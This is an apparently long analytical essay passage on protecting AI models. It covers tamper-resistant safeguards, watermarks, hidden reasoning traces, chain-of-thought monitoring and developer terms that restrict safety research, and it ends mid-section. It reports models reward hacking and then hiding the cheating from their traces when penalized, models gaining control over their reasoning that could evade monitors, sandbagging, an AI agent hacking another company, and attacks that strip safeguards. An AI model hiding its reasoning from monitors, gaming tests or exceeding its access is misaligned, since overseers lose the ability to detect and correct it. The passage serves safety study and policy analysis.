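Altering a model's outputs does not protect it from someone who holds the weights and can train them directly. Some of the first research on that problem aimed to protect the owner's property. *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) described a way to train an image classifier to work only on data its owner had authorized. The training rewarded accuracy on authorized images and, up to a limit, errors on all others. It also pushed apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of image, so that accuracy on one would not carry over to the other. The owner could authorize an image by adding a small secret pattern, and a customer without the pattern would get poor results.

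Put dangerous subjects in place of unauthorized data, and the same idea becomes a safeguard. But a safeguard has to last after an attacker starts training the model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore simulated attacks during training. Their method repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material, measures how much harmful ability results, and adjusts the original weights to reduce it. It lowers the sum

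λ₁ · (harmful ability after a simulated attack) + λ₂ · (loss of ordinary ability).

Earlier work reported safeguards that held through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then found, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, that small changes in how they ran the attack could make the same safeguards fail. The simulated attacks in the earlier work had covered only part of what a real attacker might try.

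*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) identifies a more basic weakness. Such safeguards make a model safer as it stands but leave in place the harmful knowledge from its original training, which some attacks can bring out without any fine-tuning. The paper proposes adding one of these attacks to the safety training, and doing so lowered the success rate of both that attack and fine-tuning attacks.

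Developers can instead avoid teaching the model dangerous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool.

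Filtering training data does almost nothing for an owner who wants to stop copying. A competitor can fine-tune or distill a filtered model as easily as any other, and customers who pay for help with software will rarely need the knowledge that was removed. This research came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and the UK government's AI Security Institute, among others, which fits the idea that protection with little commercial value needs other backers. But companies have filtered training data too. OpenAI did so for its open-weight gpt-oss models, perhaps because a developer that publishes its weights can't rely on content filters or account checks after release.

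### Marks and keys

A developer that can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. Ma and colleagues used their rewriting method to plant a watermark, a secret trigger paired with a fixed response, in 10% of a teacher model's traces. A student model trained on the traces learns the pair, so the owner can later send the trigger to a suspect model and check whether it gives the fixed response.

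Using five test questions, Ma and colleagues detected their mark in every trial on a student model with 8 billion weights, with no false alarms on a student trained on clean traces. On a 3-billion-weight student, they detected it in 55% of cases with five questions and 99% with 20. An older method that swaps in synonyms detected 95% of cases on the same student, but it also falsely flagged the clean student 80% of the time, so its results would be of little use in court. Ma and colleagues' mark also survived three attempts to remove it, all of which made the student worse at maths.

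Owners can plant similar pairs, called fingerprints, in the weights themselves. *OML* (Cheng, 2025) reports on a method that put 24,576 fingerprints into a model with 8 billion weights without a measurable loss of ability. The fingerprints survive further fine-tuning, although distilling the model or merging it with others can weaken them.

Fingerprints make a model harder to inspect. Safety researchers look for hidden triggers because a saboteur could use one to make a model misbehave on command. In a fingerprinted model, they might find thousands of triggers that the owner planted for honest reasons. The owner could tell them which ones to ignore, but Cheng notes that anyone who learns the secret pairs can easily defeat the fingerprint check.

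Locks go further and make a model useless without a key. In *ModelLock*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained image models on pictures altered according to a written prompt. The locked models performed well on pictures altered with the same prompt, which served as the key, but poorly on ordinary ones. In *Identity Lock*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to customized language models, which respond properly only to someone who uses their wake word. The wake word is meant to protect the customer who paid for the model if a thief gets the account password. Other researchers have applied refusal, a basic tool of safety training, to selling software by training models to refuse requests for features a customer hasn't paid for.

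An evaluator who tests a locked model needs the key, and some assurance that there isn't a second key that unlocks something else.

OML, the project that began with the start-up, stands for open, monetizable and loyal. Anyone could download an OML model and run it privately, but each request would need the owner's permission, which the owner could charge for or refuse for safety reasons. Cheng criticizes the concentration of AI in a few companies and presents OML as a way to combine openness with payment. It is difficult to tie the permission so closely to the model that nobody can remove it. Scrambling the code only slows an attacker down. Running the model with its weights encrypted is much more secure but takes about 1,000 times as much computation. Cheng concludes that absolute protection is impossible, because someone who could get unlimited permitted answers could reconstruct what the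 model does.

OML 1.0, the version that works today, uses fingerprints to catch people who run the model without paying, rather than requiring permission in advance. That may be enough to recover a licence fee, but Cheng concedes that it could increase safety risks. He writes that in dangerous uses it is too risky for humanity to "let a single harmful response be generated", and fingerprints can catch unauthorised use only after the response exists.

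### Average loss and worst case

OML 1.0 would pass a commercial test because an owner usually cares about total losses and can tolerate some theft. It would fail a safety test, which has to account for the worst thing anyone manages to do with the model.

Suppose 1,000 people try to get past a defence, and each has an independent 1% chance of success. If every success costs the owner $1 million, the defence cuts the expected loss from $1 billion to $10 million. To the owner it is 99% effective. But the probability that at least one person succeeds is

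1 − 0.99^1,000 ≈ 99.996%.

A defence that fails even once has achieved almost nothing if that one failure is enough for a catastrophe. The same is true if the first person to remove an open-weight model's safeguards posts the result online, because everyone else can then download it, just as people could download a song once somebody had broken its copy protection.

| Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes in 1,000 attempts | Chance of at least one |
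|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10 | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% |

The defence would have to stop all but one attempt in 100,000 to keep the overall risk to 1%. None of the experiments described here comes close to showing that, and a test with a few hundred attempts is too small to show it.

The calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. Few people want to cause mass harm, and with ten attempts instead of 1,000, the chance of at least one success falls to about 10%. Attempts also aren't independent, so if everyone used the same technique, they might all fail. But attackers learn from one another, so one person's success can raise the next person's chances.

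Model owners also need defences that work against the most capable copiers. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic described came from a handful of large laboratories with skilled staff, so a defence that stops only amateurs saves owners very little money. Many published tests use passive copiers, who don't try to get around the defence, so these tests fall short of the commercial standard too.

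A partly successful defence also benefits the owner and the public differently. In Allouah and colleagues' experiment, the defended teacher's adaptive student scored 52% instead of 57%. An owner gains a little from that, because a worse copy attracts fewer customers. The risk of misuse depends on whether the student is good enough to help with a particular attack, and a model that is slightly worse at school maths may well be.

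### Higher costs and more time

Researchers who build these defences can reply that an imperfect defence can still be useful. Cheng says OML has to rely on economics and on making an attack hard to compute. These obstacles reduce both the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds. If 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, are cut to 50, the probability of at least one success drops from near certainty to about 39%. If the chance per attempt is also cut to 0.1%, that probability drops to about 5%.

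Delaying copying is also valuable. In a talk published by FAR.AI, also called *Antidistillation Sampling*, one of the method's inventors acknowledges the "obvious competitive implications" and then gives a safety reason. The speaker wants closed models to stay ahead of open ones for at least a while, so that people can learn what the new models can do before anyone can clone them. Cutting copiers' monthly chance of success from 50% to 5% would raise the average wait from two months to 20, which could be long enough to fix many of the software flaws that a new model can find.

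This is a good argument for a defence that does cause delay. The results of Javaheri and colleagues suggest that mild antidistillation sampling might gain very little time against a laboratory that already planned to train its student further. *Deep Ignorance* provides better evidence, because it reports that an attacker used 300 million tokens without success.

During the months of delay, the owner also has no cheap competitor, so a company has reason to want the delay whether or not anyone uses the time for safety. The scope of a defence is better evidence of its purpose. Javaheri and colleagues think it sensible to restrict answers in a single dangerous field, as Anthropic did with hacking questions to Claude Fable 5, because few honest users lose much. A defence against commercial copying has to cover the maths, coding and general reasoning that customers pay for, so it makes the model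 slower, less accurate or harder to follow for nearly everyone.

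## Hidden reasoning and the monitoring of models

Hiding a model's reasoning trace from customers stops others from copying it. Unlike some defences that alter a model's outputs, this doesn't make the answers less accurate. But it also hides the trace from people outside the company who want to check the model's behaviour.

### Why copiers and overseers want the same text

Copiers want full reasoning traces because student models learn more from them than from summaries, as Anthropic's test of software repair showed. An overseer can use the same text to find out what a model is trying to do. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) report that models often state a plan to misbehave before acting on it, with phrases such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute.

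A monitor, usually another AI model, can read a model's reasoning trace and block the model's action or refer it to a person. Traces also help people spot unreliable tests. For example, if a model writes that it thinks it is being tested, it may be behaving differently as a result.

The design of most leading models gives some reason to expect useful information in the trace. For each token, a model passes information through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down and reads it again. If a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation, a calculation of 1,000 steps, each depending on the last, would have to pass through written text at least nine times. On easier tasks, the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, though it may do so anyway, so a monitor has less assurance that anything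 important will appear. Even on hard tasks, the text may be incomplete or difficult to understand.

Even when a trace is readable, its reader may misjudge it. In an experiment reported in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), three OpenAI models judged another model's analysis of possible security flaws in code. They saw the code, the full trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. Their majority verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case they accepted a claim that a hidden character in a string would cause a memory overflow, which a human expert rejected as technically wrong. Two people given the same material agreed with each other much more often than the AI jury agreed with either. Readers can evidently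 interpret the same trace very differently, which is a reason for more than one organization to read it.

### OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and hid their raw reasoning traces from users. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". OpenAI thought it might one day read traces for signs that a model was manipulating a user. It said this required the model to be free to express its reasoning unaltered, so it couldn't train the trace to comply with its policies or please users. It also didn't want to show users a trace without that training.

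OpenAI's statement is unusually direct evidence of a commercial motive, because OpenAI itself named competitive advantage as a reason for hiding the trace. But OpenAI didn't rank its three reasons, and hiding the trace served all of them, so the statement can't show whether OpenAI would still have hidden it if nobody had been able to train a rival model on the text.

Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training on the reasoning traces, and as a developer who builds software on these models, he objected to OpenAI's decision to hide them. Customers paid the same rate for hidden tokens as for visible output, and OpenAI advised them to allow about 25,000 for each request. ChatGPT users saw a summary of the reasoning, and OpenAI warned some who tried to get the rest that they could lose access.

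### Summaries and encrypted traces

Anthropic was more open at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave customers its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS's *Extended thinking* tells customers who want the full text from Claude 4 models to contact their account team, so some customers may be able to negotiate for reasoning that the ordinary service hides.

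A summary of a model's reasoning can mislead an overseer even if every statement in it is true. Li and colleagues point out that it may leave out hesitation, abandoned attempts and corrections, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A model might solve a problem in two ways, get different results and pick one without finding the mistake. A summary that described only the chosen method would read like a confident solution. Li and colleagues didn't test companies' summaries, so it's unclear how often this happens.

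Claude needs its earlier reasoning in a long conversation, so the customer's software sends the encrypted trace back with each new request. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains how the company now blocks the edits distillers made to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. The system returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages have changed since Claude produced the trace. Anthropic first applied this rule to new accounts, but for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, it covers every account.

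Software developers have ordinary reasons to edit a conversation, such as shortening it to save money, inserting a reminder, or adding a tool halfway through a task. Anthropic offers other ways to do these things, some still in testing. A developer can also tell the system to drop any reasoning trace that fails the check, but Claude then has to continue without that reasoning and may use many more tokens.

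The restrictions also rule out some experiments. Researchers can test whether a trace influences an answer by altering the trace and seeing whether the answer changes, but outsiders can't do this when the trace is encrypted. Another test is to keep the trace but remove something that came before it, such as a misleading hint in the question. The new check blocks this unless the researcher discards the trace.

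On four recent Claude models, only the account that produced a trace, or one linked to it, can use that trace. Another laboratory therefore can't continue a published conversation with the original reasoning in place. Anthropic gives the good privacy reason that a trace may contain personal information, which someone sharing a transcript can't see because the trace is encrypted. The rule also stops distillers from moving the traces they have collected to new accounts after a ban.

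### How hiding a trace may keep it honest

The best argument for hiding traces from the public would apply even if nobody copied models. A company that shows customers everything its model writes is accountable for all of it. An insult, a false claim about a real person or a passing thought about deceiving the user could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The company could then train the model to write more acceptable traces, and the model might learn to leave harmful plans out of its traces while still carrying them out. Korbak and colleagues warn that showing traces to users "could backfire" in this way, but don't recommend for or against showing them.

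Such training can go wrong. Suppose a model earns one point when its code passes a set of tests and loses half a point if its trace mentions cheating. The task is too hard for the model to solve honestly, but it can cheat by altering the tests.

| What the model does | What the trace mentions | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly and fails | An honest attempt | 0 |
| Cheats | The cheating | 0.5 |
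| Cheats | Nothing suspicious | 1 |

Training strengthens whatever earns the most points, so here it favours silent cheating. A larger penalty for mentioning the cheating wouldn't help. With a two-point penalty, honest failure would score higher than open cheating, but silent cheating would still score highest. Without any penalty on the trace, open and silent cheating would score the same, and the model would have no incentive to hide it. The better remedy is to penalize the cheating itself, but someone has to detect it first, often by reading the trace.

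In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The training run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. During it, words associated with reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, became 61% less common in the model's reasoning. But signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

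If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, these figures imply that total hacks rose by about 26% and silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46 for every 100 hacks at the start. Anyone who judged the model by suspicious words alone would have thought it was improving. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the traces, the model's mentions of hacking stayed about level. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although two small runs can't show how strong the effect would be in a leading model.

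OpenAI has also committed to keeping such pressure off the traces of its leading models, a policy it repeats in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The commitment covers only direct pressure. Korbak and colleagues explain that rewarding a model for attractive final answers may also alter its traces, because many of the same weights produce both. A hidden trace can therefore become a less accurate record of the model's reasoning even if nobody grades it.

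### Keeping traces from qualified outsiders

Google's accident shows what can happen when a company trains on traces, but not that letting people read them does harm. Publishing a trace doesn't change the model, so the damage begins only if the company responds to complaints by changing its training. A developer could publish its traces and promise not to train on them. Korbak and colleagues have reason to doubt that a company would keep that promise after a run of bad press, but that is a prediction about how companies behave, which Google's experiment didn't test.

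The prediction is also much weaker when the traces are shown only to a small group of evaluators. The pressure to make traces look respectable comes mainly from customers, journalists and courts. An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement and reads traces from test questions adds little to that pressure. A company might still want its model to impress an evaluator whose report could delay a release, but its own safety staff can also delay a release, and nobody suggests hiding the traces from them.

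Other reasons for withholding reasoning traces apply more directly to outsiders. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) accept that competitors could train on leaked traces, and that a trace may contain dangerous information missing from the final answer, such as part of a weapon recipe that the model then refused to provide. These risks are good reasons for contracts, secure computers and careful selection of readers, but they don't justify refusing everyone. Davies and Bearman recommend access for embedded evaluators, independent verification bodies, governments and accredited researchers.

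For a pilot assessment in early 2026, some developers let METR use internal models and read raw traces under agreed terms. Google DeepMind says it may share raw traces when doing so is proportionate to a particular safety question. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to tell evaluators about a model's architecture if this is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of accidental leaks. Developers can therefore give outsiders limited access while protecting their intellectual property, though Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's wording lets each company decide when to do so.

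Outside readers matter because a company with full access can still miss things. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI thinks its system for monitoring traces would probably have caught the hack, but the system wasn't running at the time.

The honest-trace argument works only if the developer leaves the traces alone during training. The public has to take this on trust, because customers who see summaries can't check it. The mistake Google reported shows that a developer can break its own rule without meaning to.

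### Five indicators, and how property affected the choice

Davies and Bearman wanted to help outsiders see such problems. Bearman works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and Davies did the research on a fellowship in Cambridge. They describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions, with the trace becoming less useful if any one fails. For each condition they chose an indicator that developers could report, then compared these indicators with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026.

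| Indicator | Question it answers | What a developer would disclose | Result for all three developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access | Does the model still need to reason in text? | Raw traces and relevant details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | Can a person follow the trace? | An average readability score from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the model's actual reasoning? | Results from several kinds of test | Partial |
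| Detection | Does the monitoring system catch harmful behaviour? | The share of harmful actions that escape it | Partial |
| Uplift | How much does reading the trace help? | Results for monitors that see the actions, the trace, or both | Full |

Checking whether a reasoning trace is faithful takes several tests because a trace can mislead in different ways. A tester can add a hint to a question and see whether the trace shows that the model used it. The tester can also alter the written steps to find out whether they matter, since the model should do worse if they do. Rewording the trace without changing its apparent meaning can reveal a hidden code, because the model should do worse if it relied on the exact words. The tests that alter or reword a trace require the raw text, so a customer who sees only a summary can't repeat them.

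Davies and Bearman conclude that developers could feasibly report all five indicators, because at least one company has reported something on each. For four of the five, however, no company has reported fully. Companies also use different tests and mostly run them privately on their own models, so outsiders cannot repeat the results or compare them reliably.

Davies and Bearman's choice of these indicators shows how commercial secrecy can influence people who don't work for a developer. They scored 21 candidates from 1 to 5 on five scales. Four covered how informative the measure was, whether a good method existed, whether an outsider could verify the result, and how easily a developer could collect it. The fifth, "implementation feasibility", was an estimate of how likely developers were to adopt it. A measure got the lowest mark on this scale if it posed a substantial risk to intellectual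 property and required companies to reveal more than they do now. It got the highest if it posed no such risk and some companies already published it.

Here are some of the results:

| Measure | Informative | Verifiable by outsiders | Likely to be adopted | Total out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access to traces | 5 | 5 | 4 | 22 |
| Rewording tests | 5 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Details of the base architecture | 4 | 3 | 2 | 17 |
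| Details of training environments | 4 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Training pressure on traces | 5 | 1 | 2 | 12 |

Training pressure on reasoning traces caused the problem in Google's run. Davies and Bearman call such pressure the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning and give it the highest score for informativeness. It still ranked near the bottom of the list, partly because companies consider the information highly sensitive.

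The rule about property didn't decide the outcome by itself. If training pressure had received 5 for likely adoption instead of 2, its total would have risen to 15, still well below the 19 or 20 of the three faithfulness tests that Davies and Bearman selected. Leaving out the adoption scale wouldn't have changed any of their choices. The score for outside verification lowered its total more, but secrecy contributes to that score too, because an outsider can't confirm what a company rewarded during training without seeing records that the company keeps private partly to protect its methods. Even with 4 for verification and 5 for adoption, the total would be only 18, because methods for measuring this pressure are still poor.

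Davies and Bearman also overrode the scores once in the other direction, adding architectural details to their first indicator despite its low mark for adoption. They did this because a model may keep writing traces after it no longer depends on them. To make disclosure acceptable to developers, they would give the details only to qualified outsiders.

It's reasonable to avoid asking for things that companies will certainly refuse, since a proposal can only protect people if it's adopted. But if outsiders leave out a request because they expect a refusal, the company never has to refuse or explain itself. Its interest in secrecy then affects which safety measures people propose, even though no developer took part in the decision.

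#### Symptoms and causes

All the selected measures except architecture track signs that a trace has become harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman also considered measuring causes, such as what a developer rewards in training, but thought companies much less likely to disclose these because information about training is "highly commercially sensitive". Signs are also easier for outsiders to verify, and they can be used to tell whether monitoring still works, which is the urgent question.

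Faithfulness scores are less useful for fixing unfaithful reasoning than for detecting it. A score could fall because the developer penalized parts of the reasoning trace, adopted a new architecture or changed how it rewards final answers. Without details of the training, other companies couldn't tell which practice to avoid and might repeat an expensive mistake. Safety researchers outside the companies would have to look for causes in smaller open-weight models, whose training may differ in important ways.

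Developers can disclose some information about training without publishing the full recipe. Davies and Bearman ask them to report faithfulness before and after post-training, the stage that turns a basic language model into a finished product. This could reveal that something in post-training had damaged the reasoning traces without revealing what the company did. Google went further by naming the cause of its accident and publishing the effect. It could do this without helping competitors much, since nobody would want to copy a harmful mistake.

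### When models need the trace less

In September 2026 OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, which can do many more tasks without writing out its reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. Google called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although Argon's traces remained readable. OpenAI released Astra despite the decrease it had reported, which Davies and Bearman take as a sign that reputational damage may not be enough to preserve monitoring.

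Earlier in the year, OpenAI asked 13 reasoning models to follow instructions about their reasoning traces, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. No model succeeded more than 15.4% of the time, which suggested that models would also struggle to hide bad intentions from a monitor. OpenAI now says that Astra has substantially more control over its trace than two earlier models had. Monitoring can therefore no longer rely on Astra being unable to hide bad intentions, though having this ability doesn't mean that Astra uses it to deceive anyone.

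Google says Argon's control is no higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's after adjusting for trace length. That is less comforting if Cheng is right that Gemini 3.1 Pro still has more control than any current model. Cheng says nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because OpenAI's test didn't exist yet.

These changes make limited outside access a bigger problem. When models had to write out difficult reasoning in plain language, outsiders lost less by relying on a company's summary of its monitoring results. Now they need the raw trace to see whether it is still informative, and details of the architecture to judge how much reasoning happens outside it. Press reports suggested that Astra passes information through the same layers repeatedly, which would let it reason for longer without writing anything, but OpenAI hasn't fully confirmed this.

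The commercial interest in preventing distillation gives a developer no reason to resist the trend toward models that don't write down their reasoning, because copiers can't collect it. These models may also be cheaper to run and more capable. A company that wants to keep its models' reasoning in readable text has to value oversight enough to give up some of those advantages, and may hesitate unless it knows that its competitors are doing the same.

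## Permission and access for independent researchers

Most researchers who want to test a leading model have no special agreement with its developer and accept the same terms as any other customer. Developers write those terms mainly to protect their services and their business, but the terms also determine which experiments these researchers can run without risking a closed account or a lawsuit.

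### What customers agree to

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forbid customers from using their models to develop competing ones. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers may not use Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", or "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services".

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users of ChatGPT, forbid using ChatGPT's answers to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". They also forbid trying to "discover the source code or underlying components" of OpenAI's models or "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". The April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* had similar rules against competing models and reverse engineering.

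These clauses could catch several kinds of safety research:

| Restricted conduct | Whose terms | A study the rule could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Training competing models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Training a student model on another model's answers to see whether dangerous skills or refusals carry over |
| Reverse engineering | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Working out a model's size or hidden reasoning from its answers |
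| Bypassing safety measures | OpenAI | Testing jailbreaks |
| Collecting answers automatically | OpenAI's terms for individuals | Sending thousands of test questions to ChatGPT |
| Use outside supported regions | Anthropic, Google | Repeating a published test from China |

A university that trains a small student model for an experiment sells nothing, so it could argue that its model doesn't compete with Claude. An individual subscriber has a weaker argument, because Anthropic's consumer terms include training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models" as an example of forbidden competition.

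The rule against reverse engineering can prohibit research that improves security. A language model's final layer turns an internal state of *h* numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The lists of scores can therefore vary in at most *h* independent ways, so anyone who collects more than *h* lists can work out *h*. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to measure *h* for two older OpenAI models and recover their final layers for less than $20. They had OpenAI's permission, but anyone who ran the same experiment without it would have broken the company's terms. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

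Regional limits mostly affect researchers who have done nothing suspicious. A group in China can't legitimately repeat an American team's test on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't offer the model there. If the group used a proxy service, as distillers do, Anthropic would have trouble telling the two apart.

### Warnings, bans and lawsuits

OpenAI can close an account if it decides that someone's use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else", though the user can appeal to its support team. Anthropic can suspend a business customer it reasonably believes has broken its rules. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem, but accepts no liability for lost data. It can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, which could interrupt a long study.

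When OpenAI hid o1's reasoning in September 2024, it emailed warnings to some users who tried to reveal it. In *Ban warnings fly as users dare to probe the "thoughts" of OpenAI's latest model* (2024), Edwards reported that Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, received a warning and complained that it got in the way of his safety testing. Other users said they were warned merely for mentioning a "reasoning trace". These accounts came from the recipients, and outsiders couldn't check what else they had asked the model.

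By 2026 Anthropic had automated this kind of enforcement with a classifier that detects attempts to extract a model's reasoning. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, lists common triggers, including asking the model to fill in a scratchpad before it answers or to keep private notes. Safety researchers have often given models a supposedly private scratchpad to see whether they write down a plan to deceive someone. On models with the classifier, this experiment can now produce a refusal, which Anthropic charges for. Researchers can request a summary of the reasoning instead, but it may omit the sentence they were looking for.

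A breach of contract isn't normally a crime. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not bringing computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it doesn't clearly cover a study of bias or deception. Universities also have to consider claims by third parties. If someone sues Anthropic over a customer's breach of the rules on competing models, the customer has to defend the company and pay any judgment. A small experiment is unlikely to lead to such a claim, but a cautious university lawyer might still refuse to approve the experiment.

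### Claude Fable 5 and AI development

Users can still choose to run an experiment that the terms of service forbid. In June 2026 Anthropic tried to enforce one of its terms, a ban on developing competing models, inside the model itself. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, had filters for dangerous biology and hacking that openly passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The measures against developing competing models were hidden, and under them Fable 5 still answered, but less effectively.

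The restriction covered pretraining (the long first stage of training), the systems that spread training over many computers, and the design of AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), by a software developer, quotes the original system card, Anthropic's safety document for the model, which lists the methods as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Anthropic could change the instructions Claude received, alter its internal activity as it ran, or add a small set of retrained weights.

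Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The affected requests could still be a large share of an AI laboratory's use. If 0.1% of organizations received all the weakened answers and sent an average amount of traffic, 0.03 ÷ 0.1, or 30%, of their requests would be affected. If they sent ten times the average, the figure would be 3%.

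#### The objections

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the backlash began within hours and came from both advocates of open models and safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, had been much milder about the filters that notified users, which *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes as frustrating but "intellectually consistent".

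The secrecy was a practical problem for anyone whose work depended on Claude's answers. Ready, who trains models for a small travel app, pointed out that users had no way to tell whether a bad answer meant that Claude was confused, that the problem had no solution, or that a hidden restriction had taken effect.

The hidden measures could also have spoiled safety evaluations. Suppose an outside group had tested how much Fable 5 could speed up AI research, which Anthropic itself tracks as a possible source of serious risk. The measures would have lowered the score, so the group would have reported the model as less capable than it was. Safety researchers work hard to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and here the developer would have caused the same effect on purpose.

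#### The reversal

The day after the release, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the restrictions visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives the company's explanation that a visible filter has to be robust, because people can probe it to find its limits, and that building a robust filter takes time. Anthropic said it could aim a hidden measure more narrowly and so release the model quickly with few false alarms.

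The change involved a trade-off, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms. But a visible false alarm does a researcher much less damage than a hidden one, which leads to a wrong number in the paper. A researcher who sees the false alarm can rephrase the question, use another model or report a gap in the results.

Anthropic kept the restriction but changed how it works. Willison would have preferred the company to drop it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers models up to Fable 5.2, still lists distributed training systems, AI chip design and low-level code for some non-standard chips as restricted. In Claude's own apps, flagged requests now go to Claude Opus 5 by default, with a notice. Customers who reach Claude through their own software get a refusal with a reason unless they have set up a fallback. The filter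 also checks files and search results, so a researcher could trigger it by attaching a technical paper.

Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger the block. Some safety research closely resembles the work the block targets. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, trained models from scratch on data without material about biological weapons. A team repeating this at a larger scale would need distributed training systems, and Fable might not help build them.

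#### Which model answered?

Visible switching still complicates independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the programming tool Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log instead of in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to see which answers came from Opus 4.8. They also had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days, as all Fable 5 users did.

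Switching between models can affect a sizable share of the attempts in a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts hit some kind of safety refusal, after which Opus 4.8 finished the task.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (the same weights as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards) | 88.0% |
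| Claude Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 finishing the flagged attempts | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

An evaluator who wants to measure Fable alone could exclude the flagged attempts, but the remaining tasks would no longer be a fair sample. If the filters flag mostly security tasks, and those are harder than average, excluding them would raise the score. A comparison with Mythos 5 would be better, but that model was available only to vetted partners.

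If a customer has set up Anthropic's automatic fallback, one flagged question may cause the system to send the rest of that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those later answers don't carry the usual marker of a switch, so an evaluator has to find the switch in the usage records.

#### Safety, competition or both

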